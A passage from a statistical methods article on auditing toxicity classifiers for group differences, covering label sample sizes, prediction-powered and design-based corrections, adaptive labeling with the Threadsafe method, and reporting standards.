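The table uses the calibrated models, and its numbers apply when a model predicts equally well in both groups. If the scores halve the variance only for women, each group needs about 1,300 labels for an interval of ± 2 points. An audit therefore needs more labels when the classifier misses one group's slang, even though the correction keeps the estimate unbiased.

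An audit with an interval of ± 2 points will detect a true gap of 4 points almost every time. If the true gap is 2 points, the interval will include zero in about half of audits. To have an 80% chance of detecting a 2-point gap, an audit that uses human labels without classifier scores needs about 3,530 labels per group.

A random sample of the whole platform may also contain too few comments from a small group. If a community writes 5% of the comments, a random sample of 2,000 will include only about 100 from that community. Sampling each group separately is better.

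### Unequal sampling and regression

Auditors often want to label some comments more often than others, and to control for things like the topic of a discussion. Egami, Hinck and colleagues (2023) developed design-based supervised learning (DSL) for such studies in *Using Imperfect Surrogates for Downstream Inference*. It replaces each comment's label with a corrected value:

$$\tilde y_i=\hat g_i+\frac{R_i}{q_i}\,(y_i-\hat g_i)$$

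Here $\hat g_i$ is the predicted probability that comment $i$ is toxic, $q_i$ is the probability that it is selected for labeling, and $R_i$ is 1 if people labeled it and 0 if not.

Suppose a toxic comment has a predicted probability of 0.3 and a 1 in 10 chance of being selected for human labeling. Its corrected value is 0.3 if it isn't selected and 0.3 + 10 × 0.7 = 7.3 if it is. The average over repeated sampling is 0.9 × 0.3 + 0.1 × 7.3 = 1, the true label, even though neither value looks like a sensible label. For a harmless comment with the same prediction and chance of selection, the average is 0. The auditor can therefore use the corrected values as the outcome in a regression on group, topic and anything else known about the comments.

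Without such a correction, even accurate labels can give misleading results. In a simulation by Egami and colleagues, a classifier was right 90% of the time, but the 95% intervals from a regression on its labels had a coverage of only 40%, meaning that 40% of them contained the true value. On 18 real datasets, DSL had low bias and proper coverage, and its typical errors were about as large as those of methods that guarantee neither.

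DSL requires the auditor to know every comment's chance of selection, which must be above zero. An auditor who asks people to review only the flagged comments breaks this rule, because the sample contains no information about the toxic comments the classifier missed. Very small chances also cause problems. With a 1 in 1,000 chance, the toxic comment above would get a value of about 700 if selected, and a few such values could dominate the result.

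The comments under study must also be available when labeling starts. This method can't use labels from 2026 to correct scores from 2027 without the stability assumptions discussed earlier.

### Why a correction for error rates can backfire

An older method estimates the classifier's true-positive and false-positive rates on a labeled sample, then solves the flag-rate formula for the base rate:

$$\pi=\frac{\text{flag rate}-\text{FPR}}{\text{TPR}-\text{FPR}}$$

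If the error rates are the same in both groups, FPR cancels from the gap, and the auditor can recover the true gap by dividing the measured gap by TPR − FPR. In the earlier example with equal error rates, the flag rates differed by 3 points, and dividing by 0.80 − 0.05 = 0.75 gives the true gap of 4 points.

If the classifier instead wrongly flags 9% of harmless replies to men and 5% of those to women, the measured gap is −0.7 points. Dividing by the difference between the overall rates, 0.73, gives −0.9, which is further from the truth. The division corrects the shrinkage caused by errors that both groups share, but it also enlarges the part of the gap caused by differences in their error rates.

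Yue and Vance found that the correction also more than doubled Haiku's false rise in toxicity with reply depth, from 0.93 to 2.02 points per level. They then simulated the correction with 2,000 validation labels for 471 combinations of labeler, dataset and statistic. In 89% of the combinations, the 95% intervals contained the true value less than 90% of the time, and the median coverage was zero.

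Using separate error rates for each group would solve the problem in the example, giving a base rate of (14.0 − 5)/75 = 12% for women and (14.7 − 9)/71 = 8% for men. But this requires enough labels in every group to estimate both error rates, and the prediction-powered correction can use the same labels with the full scores instead of reducing each score to above or below the threshold.

### Choosing the most useful comments to label

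Yue and Vance's method, Threadsafe, uses the same correction as DSL but is more selective about which comments people label. The auditor first scores every comment with the main labeler and a few cheap classifiers. The auditor then spends a tenth of the labeling budget on a pilot sample and uses it to train a model that predicts the human label from the scores and the comment's place in the conversation. The auditor spends the rest of the budget on four rounds of labeling, updating the model with the new labels after each round.

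In each round, a comment's chance of selection is roughly proportional to

$$|w_i|\sqrt{p_i(1-p_i)}$$

where $w_i$ is the comment's weight in the final statistic and $p_i$ is its predicted probability of being toxic. For a gap between two groups, each comment's weight is one divided by the size of its group. A comment in a group of 1,000 is therefore ten times as likely to be selected as an equally uncertain one in a group of 10,000, which gives the two groups about the same number of labels.

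At least a tenth of each round is a uniform random sample, so any comment could be selected, even one the model is confidently wrong about. Yue and Vance prove that estimates of averages, gaps and linear trends are unbiased even if the labeler is designed to mislead the audit.

To test the method, they simulated audits on datasets in which every comment already had a human label. They hid the labels, revealed some of them to each method, and checked whether its 95% interval contained the true trend. The table covers trends by reply depth, thread length and the size of an article's comment section. The lowest figures are for the worst combination of labeler, dataset, labeling budget and trend.

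| Method | Average coverage, 250 labels (lowest) | Average coverage, 1,000–8,000 labels (lowest) | Threadsafe's interval width, relative to this method's |
|---|---|---|---|
| Threadsafe | 95% (92%) | 95% (92%) | |
| DSL | 93% (79%) | 94% (88%) | 0.75 |
| PPI++ | 89% (56%) | 94% (75%) | 0.63 |
| Random labels alone | 88% (59%) | 94% (80%) | 0.51 |
| One calibration curve, then averaging | 22% (0%) | 9% (0%) | not comparable |

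The last row shows the risk of using a single calibration curve for everyone. The interval's coverage falls as the number of labels grows, because more labels narrow it around the wrong value.

The DSL estimates used the same prediction model as Threadsafe, so the difference between them comes from which comments were chosen for labeling. DSL and PPI++ are also unbiased, but here they used uniform random samples. Such samples give imprecise estimates of trends by thread length, because comments in short threads carry most of the weight and a small sample contains few of them. Threadsafe's intervals were 0.41 times as wide as those of PPI++ for the trend by comment-section size, but 0.72 times as wide for the trend by depth. In a simple comparison of two groups with separate samples, DSL and PPI++, which are easier to use, would probably do nearly as well.

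With 1,000 labels, Threadsafe's typical interval for the depth trend was ± 0.54 points, narrow enough to rule out Haiku's rise of 0.93. With 8,000 labels it was ± 0.16, still too wide to distinguish the raters' slight fall from no trend.

The number of raters per comment also affects the width of the intervals. In simulations that drew new ratings for each label, intervals were 1.53 times as wide with one rater per comment as with the dataset's existing labels, and 1.16 times as wide with a majority of three. The number of comments needed grows with the square of the width, so an audit that would need 1,000 comments with the existing labels would need about 2,300 with one rater each to get equally narrow intervals, or about 1,350 with three raters each, which is about 4,000 ratings. Using one rater per comment therefore takes fewer ratings in total, but it suits only an audit of how often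 a random rater objects.

### Group curves and second classifiers

A separate calibration curve for each group can replace the prediction-powered correction. If an auditor fits a straight line or an isotonic curve to a group's random sample, the average calibrated score in that sample equals its toxic share. Van der Laan and van der Laan show that the average calibrated score over all the group's comments is then already a corrected estimate. If the auditor fits one curve to all groups, the errors cancel across the groups combined but may not cancel within each group.

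Curves fitted separately to each group are noisy when the groups are small. For studies with many related estimates, *Prediction-Powered Inference Across Many Tasks for AI Evaluation & Social Science Research* (2026) proposes learning one recalibration from all the tasks, then correcting each task with its own labels. An auditor could likewise fit one curve to all the labels, then add each group's average error to that group's estimate. Pulling the groups' estimates towards each other instead can lower the average error across groups, but the confidence interval for any one group may no longer be valid.

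Researchers without labels often repeat the analysis with a second classifier. If the results differ, at least one must be wrong, although the auditor should first check whether the two classifiers simply flag different shares of comments. Agreement is weaker evidence, because classifiers trained on the same data can share the same errors. Detoxify was trained on Jigsaw's data, so its agreement with Perspective is little evidence that either is right.

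Classifiers can agree with each other and still differ from human raters. Yue and Vance measured how strongly toxicity spreads to replies, and the raters' labels gave a ratio of 2.39. They also ran seven classifiers at two thresholds each, and 12 of the 14 versions gave a higher ratio, including all six versions of the three classifiers trained partly on these raters' labels. A researcher could easily have taken this agreement as strong confirmation of the higher figure. The classifiers' ratios are close to what the raters' votes give under a stricter definition, where 60% of raters must call a comment toxic. Language models share errors too, and all seven that Yue and Vance tested flagged harmless comments containing "you" too often.

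Extra classifiers are more useful when an audit combines their scores into one prediction and corrects it with human labels. This gets some value from each classifier without assuming that their errors are independent. When Yue and Vance removed the cheap classifiers from Threadsafe, its intervals became 6% to 11% wider.

### What an audit should report

Readers need enough detail to tell what the audit measured and to repeat it with another model. For the replies to politicians, a report might include the following:

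| Item | Example |
|---|---|
| Construct | Rudeness towards the politician, with the full rubric |
| Raters | Three UK adults per reply, with the majority as the label and all individual ratings published |
| Sample | 1,000 random replies per group, with each reply's chance of selection |
| Model | Name, version and dates of scoring, plus the prompt and settings for a language model |
| Calibration | One curve per group, with intervals |
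| Threshold | Raw score of 0.62, meaning a 40% chance of toxicity for replies to women and 31% for replies to men |
| Results | Difference and ratio under each model, before and after correction |

Hartmann and colleagues found that many studies using Perspective didn't report their threshold, and that some set out to measure hate speech or political incivility but used the toxicity score without mentioning the difference. They cite a test on tweets by members of the US Congress in which no threshold gave Perspective an F1 score above 0.33 against human labels for incivility. Readers could notice such a mismatch if studies stated what they meant to measure and showed the calibration curve.

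The auditor should also report how many comparisons they made. Ten groups form 45 pairs, and even if there were no true differences, about two of the 95% intervals would exclude zero by chance.

If an audit reports its results before and after correction, readers can see how much of the finding depends on the model. Raw gaps from two models can differ widely, but the corrected gaps should be close because both are unbiased estimates of the same quantity. If they differ by more than sampling error can explain, the auditor should look for a mistake in the sampling, the weights or the matching of labels to comments.
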